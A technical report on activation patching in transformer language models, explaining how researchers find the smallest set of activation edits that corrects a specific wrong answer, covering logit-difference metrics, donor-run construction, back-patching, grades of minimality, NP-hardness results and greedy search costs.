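# Minimal Activation Edits That Correct a Specific Model Failure: How They Are Found, What They Disturb and Where They Stop Working

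## Correcting one wrong answer by editing activations

A language model computes each answer through a long series of intermediate numbers, called activations. A researcher with access to the model can pause the computation partway, change some of these numbers and let it continue, which sometimes corrects a wrong answer. This kind of activation editing doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), and its effect ends with the run. The technique comes from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain neural networks by studying their internal workings. Researchers there use it mostly to find out which parts of a model produce a particular behaviour. They can also use it for the narrower, more practical problem of finding the smallest set of changes that corrects a given wrong answer.

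Researchers call such sets explanations, masks, circuits or patches, depending on the paper. In this report, a *fix set* is a set of edits that together turn the wrong output into the right one on a given case.

### From tokens to scores

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. These vectors then go through a stack of layers. Within a layer, attention heads copy information from some token positions to others (only from earlier positions to later ones, in the models at issue here), and a small feed-forward network, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. Both add their output to the vector that was already there. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations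 in GPT*, write the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$ as

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $a$ is the contribution of attention and $m$ that of the MLP. This running vector, to which every layer adds, is the residual stream. The word "activation" covers any vector that the model computes at one layer and one position, so the residual stream itself is an activation, and so is the output of a single head.

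Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Large Language Models* that the final vector is the initial embedding plus the sum of what the layers added. This makes editing conceivable, because one can ask how much a particular component added and what would have happened if it had added something else.

After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities. In the simplest setting, the model outputs the token with the highest logit, appends it to the text and repeats the process. It gives a wrong answer when a wrong token has the highest logit.

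### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces chosen activations in one run with those of another and lets the model continue. It needs a failing run, which is the model's pass over the input that it gets wrong, and a donor run, the pass that supplies the replacements (usually one where the model answers correctly). The procedure is short:

1. Run the donor input through the model and store the activations.
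2. Run the failing input and record the scores.
3. Run the failing input again, and when the computation reaches a chosen unit, overwrite its activation with the stored one.
4. Let every later layer compute from the altered value without further interference.
5. Read the output and compare it with the one from step 2.

The stock illustration comes with landmarks. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, store the activations for "The Eiffel Tower is in" and copy them, one component at a time, into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now outputs "Paris", the overwritten component carried the information about which landmark it was. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts the technique for non-experts, uses the same pair. (Nothing has gone wrong in this example, of course. "Rome" is the right answer for the Colosseum. Much of the method's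 literature works with contrasts that the experimenter sets up like this, whereas a fix set needs a run in which the model really did fail.)

Copying in activations from another run can be more selective than setting them to zero (ablation), which is simpler but removes everything the unit was doing. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that the activations for "The Colosseum is in" hold many pieces of information, including that the text is English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Patching from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark and keeps the rest, while patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" changes the language and keeps the landmark. A patch can transfer only what differs between the two runs, and it may transfer all of those differences, including unwanted ones.

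The direction of copying determines what the experiment tests. Copying from a right run into a wrong one is *denoising*, and it tests whether the copied activations are sufficient to restore the right answer. Copying from a wrong run into a right one is *noising*, and it tests whether the original activations were necessary to keep the answer right. Heimersheim and Nanda use two toy circuits to show that these tests are not symmetric. Suppose a component C gives the right output only if A and B are both right. Restoring only one of them does nothing, since the other is still wrong, but breaking either one breaks the output. If C instead needs only one of the two, restoring either is enough, and breaking just one has no effect because the other is still right.

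A fix set is defined in terms of denoising, so it has to restore an answer, but its members need not each be necessary to the model in general. The toy circuits show two ways the search for a fix set can go wrong. If the model needs A and B together, testing edits one at a time will make both look useless. If either is enough, there are two equally good fix sets, and finding one does not rule out the other.

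### Keeping score

"Did the answer flip?" is a crude measure. An edit that takes the model nine-tenths of the way to the right answer scores the same as one that does nothing. The usual remedy is the logit difference, the model's score for the correct token minus its score for the wrong one:

$$\mathrm{LD} = \mathrm{logit}(\text{correct}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{wrong})$$

The logit difference, which is the correct token's logit minus the wrong token's, is negative in a failing run, and the answer flips when it passes zero. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer it to other metrics, partly because it cancels out the effect of any component that raises both logits equally, and partly because components add to logits roughly linearly. Their effect on probabilities is not linear, so a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting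 probability.

To compare edits across cases, researchers put the logit difference on a common scale. Recovery is the share of the gap between failing run and donor run that a set of edits closes:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{failing}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{donor}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{failing}}}$$

A normalised logit difference of zero means that the patch had no effect, and one means that it brought the difference to the donor's level. The score is negative when the donor's activation moves the difference away from that level. Zhang and Nanda normalise in this way, and van Duijn and colleagues compute the same ratio from probabilities instead of logits.

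This example uses invented numbers. A model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney", but answers "Canberra" when the question is reworded. The reworded run is the donor run. The edit may overwrite the outputs of four heads, A to D.

| Heads overwritten | Canberra | Sydney | Logit difference | Recovery | Correct token ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (failing run) | 12.0 | 14.0 | −2.0 | 0.00 | no |
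| A | 13.0 | 13.5 | −0.5 | 0.30 | no |
| B | 12.5 | 13.5 | −1.0 | 0.20 | no |
| C | 12.5 | 14.0 | −1.5 | 0.10 | no |
| A and C | 13.5 | 13.5 | 0.0 | 0.40 | tie |
| A and B | 13.5 | 13.0 | +0.5 | 0.50 | yes |
| A, B and C | 14.0 | 13.0 | +1.0 | 0.60 | yes |
| D | 8.0 | 7.5 | +0.5 | 0.50 | yes |
| (donor run) | 15.0 | 12.0 | +3.0 | 1.00 | yes |

For A and B together the patched difference is 0.5, so recovery is (0.5 + 2.0) / (3.0 + 2.0) = 0.50. Flipping the answer takes a recovery above 0.40, because the failing run starts 2.0 below zero and the full gap is 5.0. If the model had been only slightly wrong, a recovery of 0.05 might have flipped the answer. High recovery and a flipped answer are therefore different results, and a case the model nearly got right will have a small fix set for that reason alone.

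The head D row is worrying because this single edit recovers as much of the logit difference as A and B together, but does so by lowering the logits of both cities. If the logit of "the" stays at 9.0 throughout, the model with D overwritten outputs "the" instead of Canberra or Sydney. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of this false positive. The failing run gives the wrong token a high logit, so a patch that damages the model indiscriminately will lower that logit and improve the difference. They advise looking at the individual logits as well.

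### The problem, stated exactly

Let $U$ be the collection of units that one is allowed to overwrite, for instance every attention head at every token position. For any subset $S$ of $U$, run the failing input, overwrite each unit in $S$ with its value from the donor run, and write $\mathrm{LD}(S)$ for the resulting logit difference. With nothing overwritten, $\mathrm{LD}(\varnothing)$ is below zero, since the model fails. The fix-set problem is then

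$$\min_{S \subseteq U} |S| \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathrm{LD}(S) > 0$$

and, if one also wants protection against edits like the one to head D,

$$\mathrm{side}(S) \le \varepsilon$$

where $\mathrm{side}(S)$ measures how much else the edits change and $\varepsilon$ is the most that one will put up with.

Researchers commonly score a set of edits as a whole, but less often require the smallest set. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), for example, defines its patch score for a set of internal states. Heimersheim and Nanda say that work in their field typically claims to have found a sufficient set of components, not the smallest one. They suggest thinking in terms of a trade-off curve, on which getting 80% of the performance from 1% of the components is more impressive than getting 90% from 10%. The fix-set problem is to find the point on that curve where the model's answer becomes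 correct.

The answer depends heavily on $U$, so the size of a fix set is meaningful only relative to the units available to edit. If $U$ includes the residual stream after the last layer, at the final position, then a fix set with one member always exists. Copying the donor's vector there makes the model reproduce the donor's scores exactly, because the scores depend on nothing else. This solution is valid but useless as an explanation.

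$\mathrm{LD}(S)$ also does not have to grow as $S$ grows. Some heads consistently push the model away from the right answer, and adding the donor's output for such a head to a set that already fixes the answer may undo the fix. The smallest version of GPT-2, a model family that OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 attention heads. Even if each head counts as one unit across all positions, there are $2^{144}$ subsets, or about $2 \times 10^{43}$. Finding the smallest set, or even a set from which no edit can be removed without losing the fix, therefore requires a search method that doesn't try every subset.

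### Steering, weight edits and circuits

Steering is similar to patching and easily confused with it. It adds a fixed direction to the activations, usually at many positions and without a matched donor run. The direction typically comes from comparing many examples of one behaviour with many of another. The experimenter chooses how strongly to apply it, whereas the strength of a patch is set by the activations in the donor run.

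*Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) tests several ways of correcting a single failure in models from five open families, which act as agents in a tiny workspace. A user asks for the draft addressed to Sam, and the model asks which draft the user means, even though exactly one is addressed to Sam. The researchers took a direction that separates asking from acting, at one layer and at the last token of the prompt, and set the activation's coordinate along it to a new value. When that value was typical of runs in which the model acted, which is roughly what a donor would supply along that direction, the edit corrected only 12–20% of new cases in four of the families and 75% in the fifth. Pushing the coordinate well past the typical value corrected 72–100%. Random directions under the same procedure almost never worked. In this case, the more effective edit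 used a value beyond the usual range, which a faithful copy from a typical donor would not have supplied.

Changing the weights is a bigger step, because the change stays in force for every later input. Meng and colleagues did it with a method they named Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, which can make a model place the Space Needle in Paris. They treat one MLP weight matrix $W$ as a store of associations: a vector $k_*$ stands for the subject, and the matrix should return a vector $v_*$ that leads the model to the desired fact. The update is

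$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$$

where $C$ summarises which input vectors the matrix usually receives and $\Lambda$ is in proportion to the error that the old matrix makes on the new association. The formula disturbs the other stored associations as little as possible. Curiously, the method begins with an activation edit. To find $v_*$, Meng and colleagues search for a vector that produces the desired answer when they substitute it for the MLP's output, with a penalty for altering what the model predicts about the subject in general. Only then do they write it into the weights.

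A weight edit can fail in the same layers where an activation edit works. Zavattari and colleagues trained a small add-on to the weights of five model families, restricted to the layers that their activation edits had picked out. The add-on met every criterion they had set in advance on one family. It failed on three others, where ordinary training on the same corrections did better, and on the fifth the result depended on the random seed. A geometric rule they had written down to predict which models would respond also failed.

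A fix set can leave out parts of a circuit, even though their definitions sound similar. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) defines a circuit as a minimal subset of components "causally sufficient to reproduce a target model behavior". In another toy example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model uses two components to complete "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Both belong to the circuit, and noising finds both. But in a run on random words, restoring the neuron alone brings "Prize" back, because its stored activation already reflects what the head did. The fix set therefore contains only the neuron. Heimersheim and Nanda describe what denoising finds as a cross-section of the circuit. A fix set can be pictured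 the same way, as the place where right values replace wrong ones, but it doesn't show how the model produced the right values.

### From mediation analysis to real failures

Causal mediation analysis, which is older than language models, separates a direct effect from one that passes through an intermediate variable. For example, a drug may cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, and the aspirin may also affect the illness. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) treated neurons and attention heads as the intermediate variables. In its example, the prompt was "The nurse said that", and the model gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. Vig and colleagues then ran the original prompt with a component set to the value it takes in the altered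 prompt, which is essentially activation patching.

They also patched heads in groups. On a set of sentences about pronouns, overwriting 10 of the 144 heads in the smallest GPT-2 matched the effect of overwriting all 144. This early experiment resembles the fix-set search, but its target was an average over many sentences rather than the correction of one. Across the models and datasets they tried, the sum of the heads' separate effects came within about 11% of the effect of overwriting them together, so these heads were almost as additive as the invented ones in the table above, though other heads may not be.

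Meng and colleagues popularized the technique as causal tracing. They took 1,000 factual statements, added random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens to obscure the subject, and restored single activations from the undisturbed run. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one residual-stream vector, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. That is a large share for one vector, but the failures were artificial. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs in groups of five layers and found that the peak effect in the middle layers was two to five times as high with noise as when they swapped one subject for another. Patching results evidently depend in part on how the run was corrupted.

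Work from 2026 applies patching to errors that models make on their own. These corrections are harder to score because there is often no single correct token to compare with a single wrong one. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) covers 215 cases in which a model's compliance with one instruction flipped. After each patch, the model generated a complete new answer, and the official checker for IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can verify, tested whether the answer now complied.

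For real failures, the donor activation can come from another run on the same question. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) copies a residual-stream vector from a run in which the model reasons step by step into the last position of a run in which it must answer immediately. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) pairs a correct and a hallucinated run of the same prompt and adds two controls that could help test any claimed fix. One takes the donor from a correct run on a different prompt, to check whether any activation from a correct run would work. The other takes it from a second hallucinated run of the same prompt, to check whether any disturbance would be enough.

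Editing activations does not correct every real failure. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) patched the residual stream one layer at a time from correct into incorrect runs, and no layer or band of layers stood out as the place where the correct token's score recovered. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) took problems that a model solved on some attempts but not others, and mixed activations from a correct attempt into a wrong one. With equal parts of each, the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell to zero. The proposed explanation is that the imported activations did not fit the computation around them because they came from a run that had reached the right answer through different text.

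## What to edit and where the replacement values come from

When a model gets a question wrong, the experimenter has a failing run but no donor run to take replacement values from. The experimenter has to construct one, and each way of doing so assumes something about what went wrong.

### Changing the prompt

A common way to get replacement values is to change the prompt as little as possible until the model answers correctly, then copy activations from that run. In *Racing Thoughts*, Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024) took yes-or-no questions that Gemma 2, an open model from Google, answered well until they added unrelated sentences. One prompt contains "I am holding a fishing rod. I see a bank" and asks whether the bank is a geographical feature. The donor run used the same prompt without the added sentences, and they copied only the residual-stream vector at the last token of the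 word in question, here "bank". This can work only if the extra text kept the model from working out which bank was meant and the vector at that token holds the result. Accuracy rose on all three of their datasets, although they searched over layers for each pair of questions and counted a success if any layer worked.

If the format or an instruction causes the failure, the donor prompt can keep the question and change only that part. For example, some models answer that 9.11 is larger than 9.8 in one prompt format but not in another. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the two prompts differ only in the system instruction, which asks for either step-by-step reasoning or the bare answer. *Represented but misread* (2026) keeps the prompt the same and swaps activations between the versions of a model before and after post-training, the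 stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

### Matching token positions

Copying an activation also requires matching positions between the two prompts. If the prompts have the same number of tokens and differ in one word, the seventh position in one corresponds to the seventh in the other. If the donor prompt has an extra token near the start, every later token shifts by one, and copying by position number puts those vectors on the wrong tokens. Rewording causes a bigger problem, because the same word can then follow different text. "Australia" comes after "capital" in "The capital of Australia is" but before it in "Australia's capital city is". Its vector in the second prompt cannot reflect the word "capital", because a vector depends only on its own token and those before it.

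*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) points out that there is no reason to patch activations at tokens before the first changed one. Information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones, so those activations are the same in both runs.

Researchers mostly avoid the problem by restricting what they compare. Zhang and Nanda swap only phrases with equal numbers of tokens. Lepori and colleagues match a single word. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) use a template for each task in which each position always holds the same type of token, and they discard prompts that don't fit. Even this template fails when they compare a question about a picture with the same question about a text, because no single word corresponds to a single patch of the image. For those positions, they compare components and ignore where in the input the components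 act.

Matching positions can require a guess about how the model works. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, gave two models questions with four lettered options. In one test, they swapped the right option's text with another option's, leaving the letters in place. The donor's vector for "(A) white" could then go to the line that now contains "white" or to the line that still begins with "A". In Llama 3.2 3B, copying whole residual-stream vectors at the line breaks recovered 70% of the gap in the right answer's logit when the vectors were matched by text, and 18% when they were matched by letter. In Qwen3 8B, matching by letter recovered 91% of the gap, compared with 71% for matching by text.

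### When the experimenter makes the failure

In 2023 Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of producing the pair of runs by starting instead with a prompt that the model gets right and corrupting it. One adds noise to the embeddings of the key tokens, as in causal tracing, which avoids the problem of aligning tokens between the two runs because the tokens stay the same. The other replaces those tokens with similar ones.

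Zhang and Nanda tested the smallest GPT-2 on sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end in "Mary". Earlier work had found a few attention heads, called name movers, that attend to the right name and copy it to the output. On intact prompts, these heads gave "Mary" 0.58 of their attention. Adding noise to the second "John" made them split their attention between the names, 0.26 to 0.21, whereas replacing that token with "Mary" only swapped the two names' roles. Zhang and Nanda then restored the heads in earlier layers that direct the name movers. Recovery was 1.04 after token replacement and 0.49 after noise. They suspect that noise puts the model into states unlike any it normally produces, and they recommend token replacement wherever a suitable token exists.

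The choice of metric also changed the results. One head in this model makes the right name less likely. It stood out from the other heads when effects were measured by logit difference, which has no lower limit, but not when they were measured by probability. The right name had a probability of only 0.03 in the spoiled run, so no patch could lower it by more than that.

The results also depended on which tokens were corrupted. Most methods found one of the three name movers when the second "John" was changed, and almost all found all three when the first "John" and "Mary" were changed. In a real failure, the choice of donor prompt has the same effect because it determines which differences a patch can carry over.

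### A donor that makes the same mistake

A donor prompt that looks well matched can still be useless. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) asked the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for one-word answers but forbade the obvious word, for example asking for the capital of France without "Paris". The model often gave the forbidden word. For 250 prompts, half of them failures, Rana ran the same question without the prohibition and copied the residual-stream vector from that run into the run with the prohibition, one layer at a time, at the position just before the answer.

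In the failures, the edit lowered the forbidden word's probability most at layer 24 of 28, by 0.15 on average. In the successes, it raised the probability by up to 0.38. Below layer 18 it had almost no effect, because later layers could still access the prohibition from other positions.

These results are about what one should expect, because nothing in the unprohibited run suppresses the word and the model usually produces it. Such a donor can remove suppression that was working but can't add any. It helps only where mentioning the word had made the model more likely to say it, which happened in 27% of the failures in Rana's full set of 2,500 prompts. Rana's 250 prompts came evenly from five bands of difficulty, which makes the donor look better than it is. In the full set, 438 of the 624 failures fell in the band where the obvious word is most likely. There the prohibition had lowered the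 word's probability by 0.19 on average, so removing that effect makes the word more likely. A better donor might be a prompt that rules out "Paris" without naming it and that the model obeys. Rana suggests such wordings ("Do not mention any cities") but did not test them.

(Rana also had to rerun everything after a first version of the paper, in which the patching code reused a cached state that earlier patches had already modified. Each patch needs a fresh run.)

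### The model's own later layers

Back-patching needs no second prompt. The experimenter takes an activation from a late layer of the failing run and inserts it at an earlier layer, at the same position, in a rerun of the same prompt. The assumption is that the model computed something useful too late for the remaining layers to use it.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Hopping Too Late* for two-step questions, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They selected failures in which the model could answer each step separately (John Lennon performed "Imagine", and his spouse was Yoko Ono) but not the combined question. When the model answered correctly, it tended to complete the first step in the early layers and the second in later ones. If it completes the first step late, the remaining layers may not contain the fact needed for the second.

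Biran and colleagues tried back-patching at two positions, the last token of the first step ("Imagine") and the last token of the prompt. Across six models from the Llama and Pythia families, it rescued 32% to 66% of the failures. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the figures were 39% and 47%. But a failure counted as rescued if any combination of a source layer and an earlier target layer gave the right answer, and a model with 32 layers has 496 such combinations. They also report that all the questions the model already got right stayed right, but under the same rule this means only that at least one combination for each question left the answer correct. They say the method is impractical for running a model because nobody knows beforehand which layers to choose, and that letting the model reason in writing would work far better.

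With so many attempts, some rescues could be luck. To test this, Lepori and colleagues took the distracted questions on which they had used back-patching and added random noise instead, with twenty draws at each layer they tried. Noise helped a little, and back-patching helped much more. But the noise was only 1% or 5% of the size of the activation, and a state from many layers later probably differs from the original by far more, so the control does not rule out that a larger random disturbance would work as well. In a more convincing test, they held the late vector fixed through every layer between target and source, so that the model could not process it further. The gains were similar, so the benefit seems to come from having the information earlier and not from extra computation.

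Nikankin and colleagues used a fixed choice of layers for each task and model, and found a smaller gain than Biran's. In three vision-language models answering questions about images, they copied the activations at every image position back to earlier layers. Accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, which closed about a third of the gap between the image questions and the same questions in text. The tasks differ from Biran's, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but much of Biran's larger figure surely comes from choosing layers separately for each case.

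Back-patching also has no recovery score. The donor run and the failing run are the same run, so there is no difference between them to recover. The experimenter can only check whether the answer flips.

### Averages and optimised constants

A replacement value need not come from any particular run. The experimenter can average a component's output over many prompts, or search for the constant that does the least damage. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define the best constant for a component $A$ as

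$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(x, a),\, M(x)\big)$$

where $M(x)$ is the model's normal output on prompt $x$, $M_A(x,a)$ is its output with the component set to $a$, $D$ is the collection of prompts for the task, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two outputs are. They start from the average and improve it by gradient descent.

Their reason is that a replacement can do harm in two ways. It deletes the information that the component carried about the prompt, and it may also insert false or contradictory information, which they call spoofing. For the median component on the task with John and Mary, the optimal constant caused 33% as much loss as the average, 18% as much as a value from another random prompt and 11% as much as zero. Since all four replacements delete all the information about the prompt, the extra loss from the other three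 must come from spoofing.

A constant is the same for every prompt, so it can disable a harmful component but cannot supply a missing fact. The formula also rewards agreement with the model's usual output, including its mistakes, so it would have to change to correct errors. One could replace $M(x)$ with the right answer, but with only one failing case the optimiser may find a vector that simply produces that answer, which would reveal little about what went wrong.

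Sometimes removing the original activation is enough to correct a failure, and the content of the replacement hardly matters. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) studied Pythia models early in training, when they rank the repeated name above the correct one ("John gave a drink to John"). In the 160-million-parameter model, the average logit difference was −0.753. Overwriting the residual stream at the second "John" with activations from a matched prompt, in which Alice gives the drink, raised it to +0.200. A random vector of the same length raised it to +0.167. Almost none of the improvement therefore depended on the information in the matched prompt's activations, though without the random control the patch would have looked like a successful transfer of that information.

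For individual heads, Dahiya and Blondin then replaced the outputs of a preselected set with averages over prompts in which no name repeats. They avoided donor prompts because the donor's own names can compete with the repeated one. The logit difference improved in all four models they tested, by 0.18 to 0.80.

### What counts as one edit

Two fix sets with the same number of edits can differ enormously in how much they replace. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, each residual-stream vector has 4,096 numbers. At a single token position, the choices are these:

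| Unit | Numbers set by one edit | Units available at one position |
|---|---|---|
| Residual-stream vector after a layer | 4,096 | 32 |
| Output of a layer's attention or MLP | 4,096 | 64 |
| Output of one attention head | 128 | 1,024 |
| One MLP neuron | 1 | 458,752 |
| Coordinate along one feature direction | 1 | depends on the dictionary |

A fix set of one residual-stream vector therefore replaces more than ten times as many numbers as a fix set of three heads. It also covers much more of the computation, since after layer 16 that vector includes the output of 512 heads and 16 MLPs. In Rana's patches, replacing one layer's attention output never changed the forbidden word's probability by more than 0.10, while replacing the residual stream changed it by up to 0.38.

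The table counts each position separately, so overwriting a head at every position in a 20-token prompt would be 20 edits, though Zhang and Nanda call it one head. Nikankin and colleagues also count each position separately, and their circuits for image questions contain 15% of all components, against 7% for text, largely because images take up more tokens. Patching a window of layers is also more than one edit, but the edits are not independent. When Zhang and Nanda patched five neighbouring MLP layers of GPT-2 XL together, the peak effect was 1.75 times the sum of the five separate effects.

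At the small end, an edit moves an activation along one direction and leaves everything at right angles to it alone. Wong and colleagues write it as

$$r_{\text{patched}} = r_{\text{failing}} + \big(w^{\top} r_{\text{donor}} - w^{\top} r_{\text{failing}}\big)\, w$$

where $r$ is the residual-stream vector and $w$ is a direction of length one. All 4,096 entries of a vector may change, but only in fixed proportions, so the edit sets a single number. It is the smallest change that gives the activation the donor's value along $w$.

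A smaller edit can work better than a larger one. In the test where Wong and colleagues matched options by letter, copying the whole vector in Llama 3.2 3B recovered 18% of the gap, while moving along one direction recovered 75%. They suggest that copying the whole vector also brought over details of the donor's option text, which conflicted with the new context. In Qwen3 8B, copying the whole vector worked better, recovering 91% of the gap compared with 38% for the single direction.

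Their direction came from a linear classifier they had trained on roughly 2,100 science questions to tell whether an option is correct. This training has to happen before the search for a fix set begins, and the edit count does not include it. If one could choose $w$ freely for each failure, one could set it to the direction from the failing run's vector to the donor's. The formula would then become a full replacement, giving all 4,096 numbers the donor's values while counting as a single edit. Counting edits along directions is meaningful only if the list of directions is fixed in advance, for example by a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break activations down into a few directions from a large dictionary.

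## What "smallest" means and how greedy search looks for it

A fixed list of units lets us count edits, but "the smallest set" can still mean several things. It can mean that no edit in the set can be left out, or, more strongly, that no other set that corrects the failure has fewer edits. With search methods that take little compute, we can usually claim only the first.

### Four grades of minimality

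Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, define four grades of minimality for circuits. They keep some of a network's components running and hold the rest at substitute values. The circuit is faithful if its output still matches that of the whole network. Their toy example has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and six components:

$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0$$

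The symbol $\oplus$ stands for XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, so any value XORed with itself gives 0. The network XORs all six components. Since $v_2$ cancels $v_3$ and $v_4$ cancels $v_5$, the output is always $x_2$. A circuit is faithful if its members alone give $x_2$ for every input.

| Grade | Requirement, besides being faithful | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | there is at least one member whose removal breaks the circuit | all six |
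| Locally minimal | removing any single member breaks it | $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ |
| Subset-minimal | no smaller set inside it works | $\{v_2, v_4\}$ |
| Cardinally minimal | no working set anywhere has fewer members | $\{v_1\}$ |

The set $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ shows how weak local minimality is. Without $v_1$ the output is always 0, and without $v_2$ or $v_3$ there is a stray $x_1$ in the sum. Each member therefore looks essential, yet removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together leaves $v_1$, which works by itself. Subset-minimality rules this out, but it can still miss the smallest set. $\{v_2, v_4\}$ gives $x_1 \oplus x_1 \oplus x_2 = x_2$ and neither member works alone, but it is twice as big as $\{v_1\}$. (Hadad and colleagues illustrate quasi-minimality with $\{v_1, \dots, v_5\}$. That set is also locally minimal, since removing any of the five breaks it, although it has five times as many members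 as it needs.)

The definitions require only a condition that a set either meets or doesn't, so they also apply to fix sets. Here the condition is $\mathrm{LD}(S) > 0$, and removing a member means letting that unit compute its own value again in the failing run. A quasi-minimal fix set has at least one edit whose removal undoes the fix, and in a locally minimal one, removing any single edit undoes it.

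A search for edits may lack a working set to start from, unlike a search for circuits, where the whole network always matches itself. Overwriting every head in a failing run with donor values may not flip the answer, because the token embeddings still come from the failing prompt and the MLPs still respond to them.

### Why exact search is out of reach

The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 1,024 attention heads. Testing each one alone takes 1,024 runs, while testing every pair takes 523,776 and every triple takes 178,433,024. At an assumed but plausible rate of 100 runs a second, the pairs would take about an hour and a half, the triples about three weeks, and the sets of four more than fourteen years. Counting each head separately at each of 20 token positions would raise the number of pairs to more than 209 million.

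Someone who finds a fix set of two heads can therefore prove it is the smallest by testing every single head. For a set of three, the proof also requires testing every pair, which adds half a million runs. That takes a lot of compute but is possible. For sets larger than about four, a proof would need a more efficient method than testing every smaller combination.

There are strong reasons to doubt that any method is both fast and always right. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses a range of such search problems for multi-layer perceptrons, with single neurons as the units. One of them, bounded circuit patching, is close to the search for a fix set. The task is to find at most $k$ neurons such that, when these take their activations from the run on one input $y$ and the other neurons take theirs from the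 run on another input $x$, the output is the one for $y$. (The definition allows multiple inputs $x$, and the same neurons must work for all of them.) For a fix set, $y$ is the donor prompt and $x$ the failing one. A fix set is less demanding in that it only has to put the right token ahead. It also differs in letting later units recompute their values.

Adolfi and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete. Unless P equals NP, which few computer scientists expect, no method can solve every instance in time that grows polynomially with the size of the network. Some NP-complete problems become manageable when one quantity stays small, but this problem is also W[2]-hard with $k$ as the parameter. It remains so when the network's depth, number of outputs and largest weight and bias are also parameters. Under standard assumptions, this rules out algorithms whose running time is some function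 of those parameters multiplied by a fixed power of the network's size, so even small fix sets can be hard to find in big networks.

Finding a nearly smallest set is hard too. Adolfi and colleagues show that no efficient method can guarantee a set within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within any fixed percentage of it. They also rule out three kinds of probabilistic shortcut, such as methods that are right on all but a few inputs.

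These are worst-case results. They show that no fast method works on every network, but the problem might be easier for trained networks. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge this but think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. They also see a practical benefit in the problem being NP-complete, since any such problem can be translated into a logical formula and given to solvers that engineers have spent decades improving. For a large language model, that formula would have to encode the network's arithmetic, which limits the usefulness of this approach at present.

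Quasi-minimal sets, by contrast, are easy to find. Suppose the 1,024 heads are in an arbitrary order and overwriting all of them flips the answer. The search starts by overwriting only the first 512. If the answer flips, it tries the first 256 next, and if not, the first 768. After ten such halvings, it has found a point where, say, overwriting the first 637 heads works but overwriting the first 636 does not. Head 637 therefore can't be removed from this set. This is a weak guarantee, because the search doesn't show whether any of the other 636 heads are needed.

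### Ranking, adding and pruning

In practice, researchers use three simple procedures, alone or in combination.

One-shot ranking overwrites each unit alone, sorts the units by how much each edit improves the logit difference, and takes the top $k$. It measures the combined effect of the edits only after choosing them.

Forward greedy addition also starts by testing each unit alone, but it keeps only the best one. It then tests each remaining unit together with those already kept, adds the best, and repeats until the answer flips. The same procedure can choose a set of patch locations that together correct the answers to many questions.

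Backward pruning starts from a set that already works and removes edits one at a time, restoring an edit whenever the answer goes wrong without it. A single pass tests each edit once, and repeating the passes until no edit can be removed guarantees a locally minimal set.

| Method | Runs for $n$ units | With 1,024 heads |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot ranking, top $k$ | $n + k - 1$ | 1,031 for $k = 8$ |
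| Forward greedy, $k$ edits | $kn - k(k-1)/2$ | 8,164 for $k = 8$ |
| Backward pruning, one pass | $n$ | 1,024 |
| Backward pruning, repeated | up to $n(n+1)/2$ | up to 524,800 |

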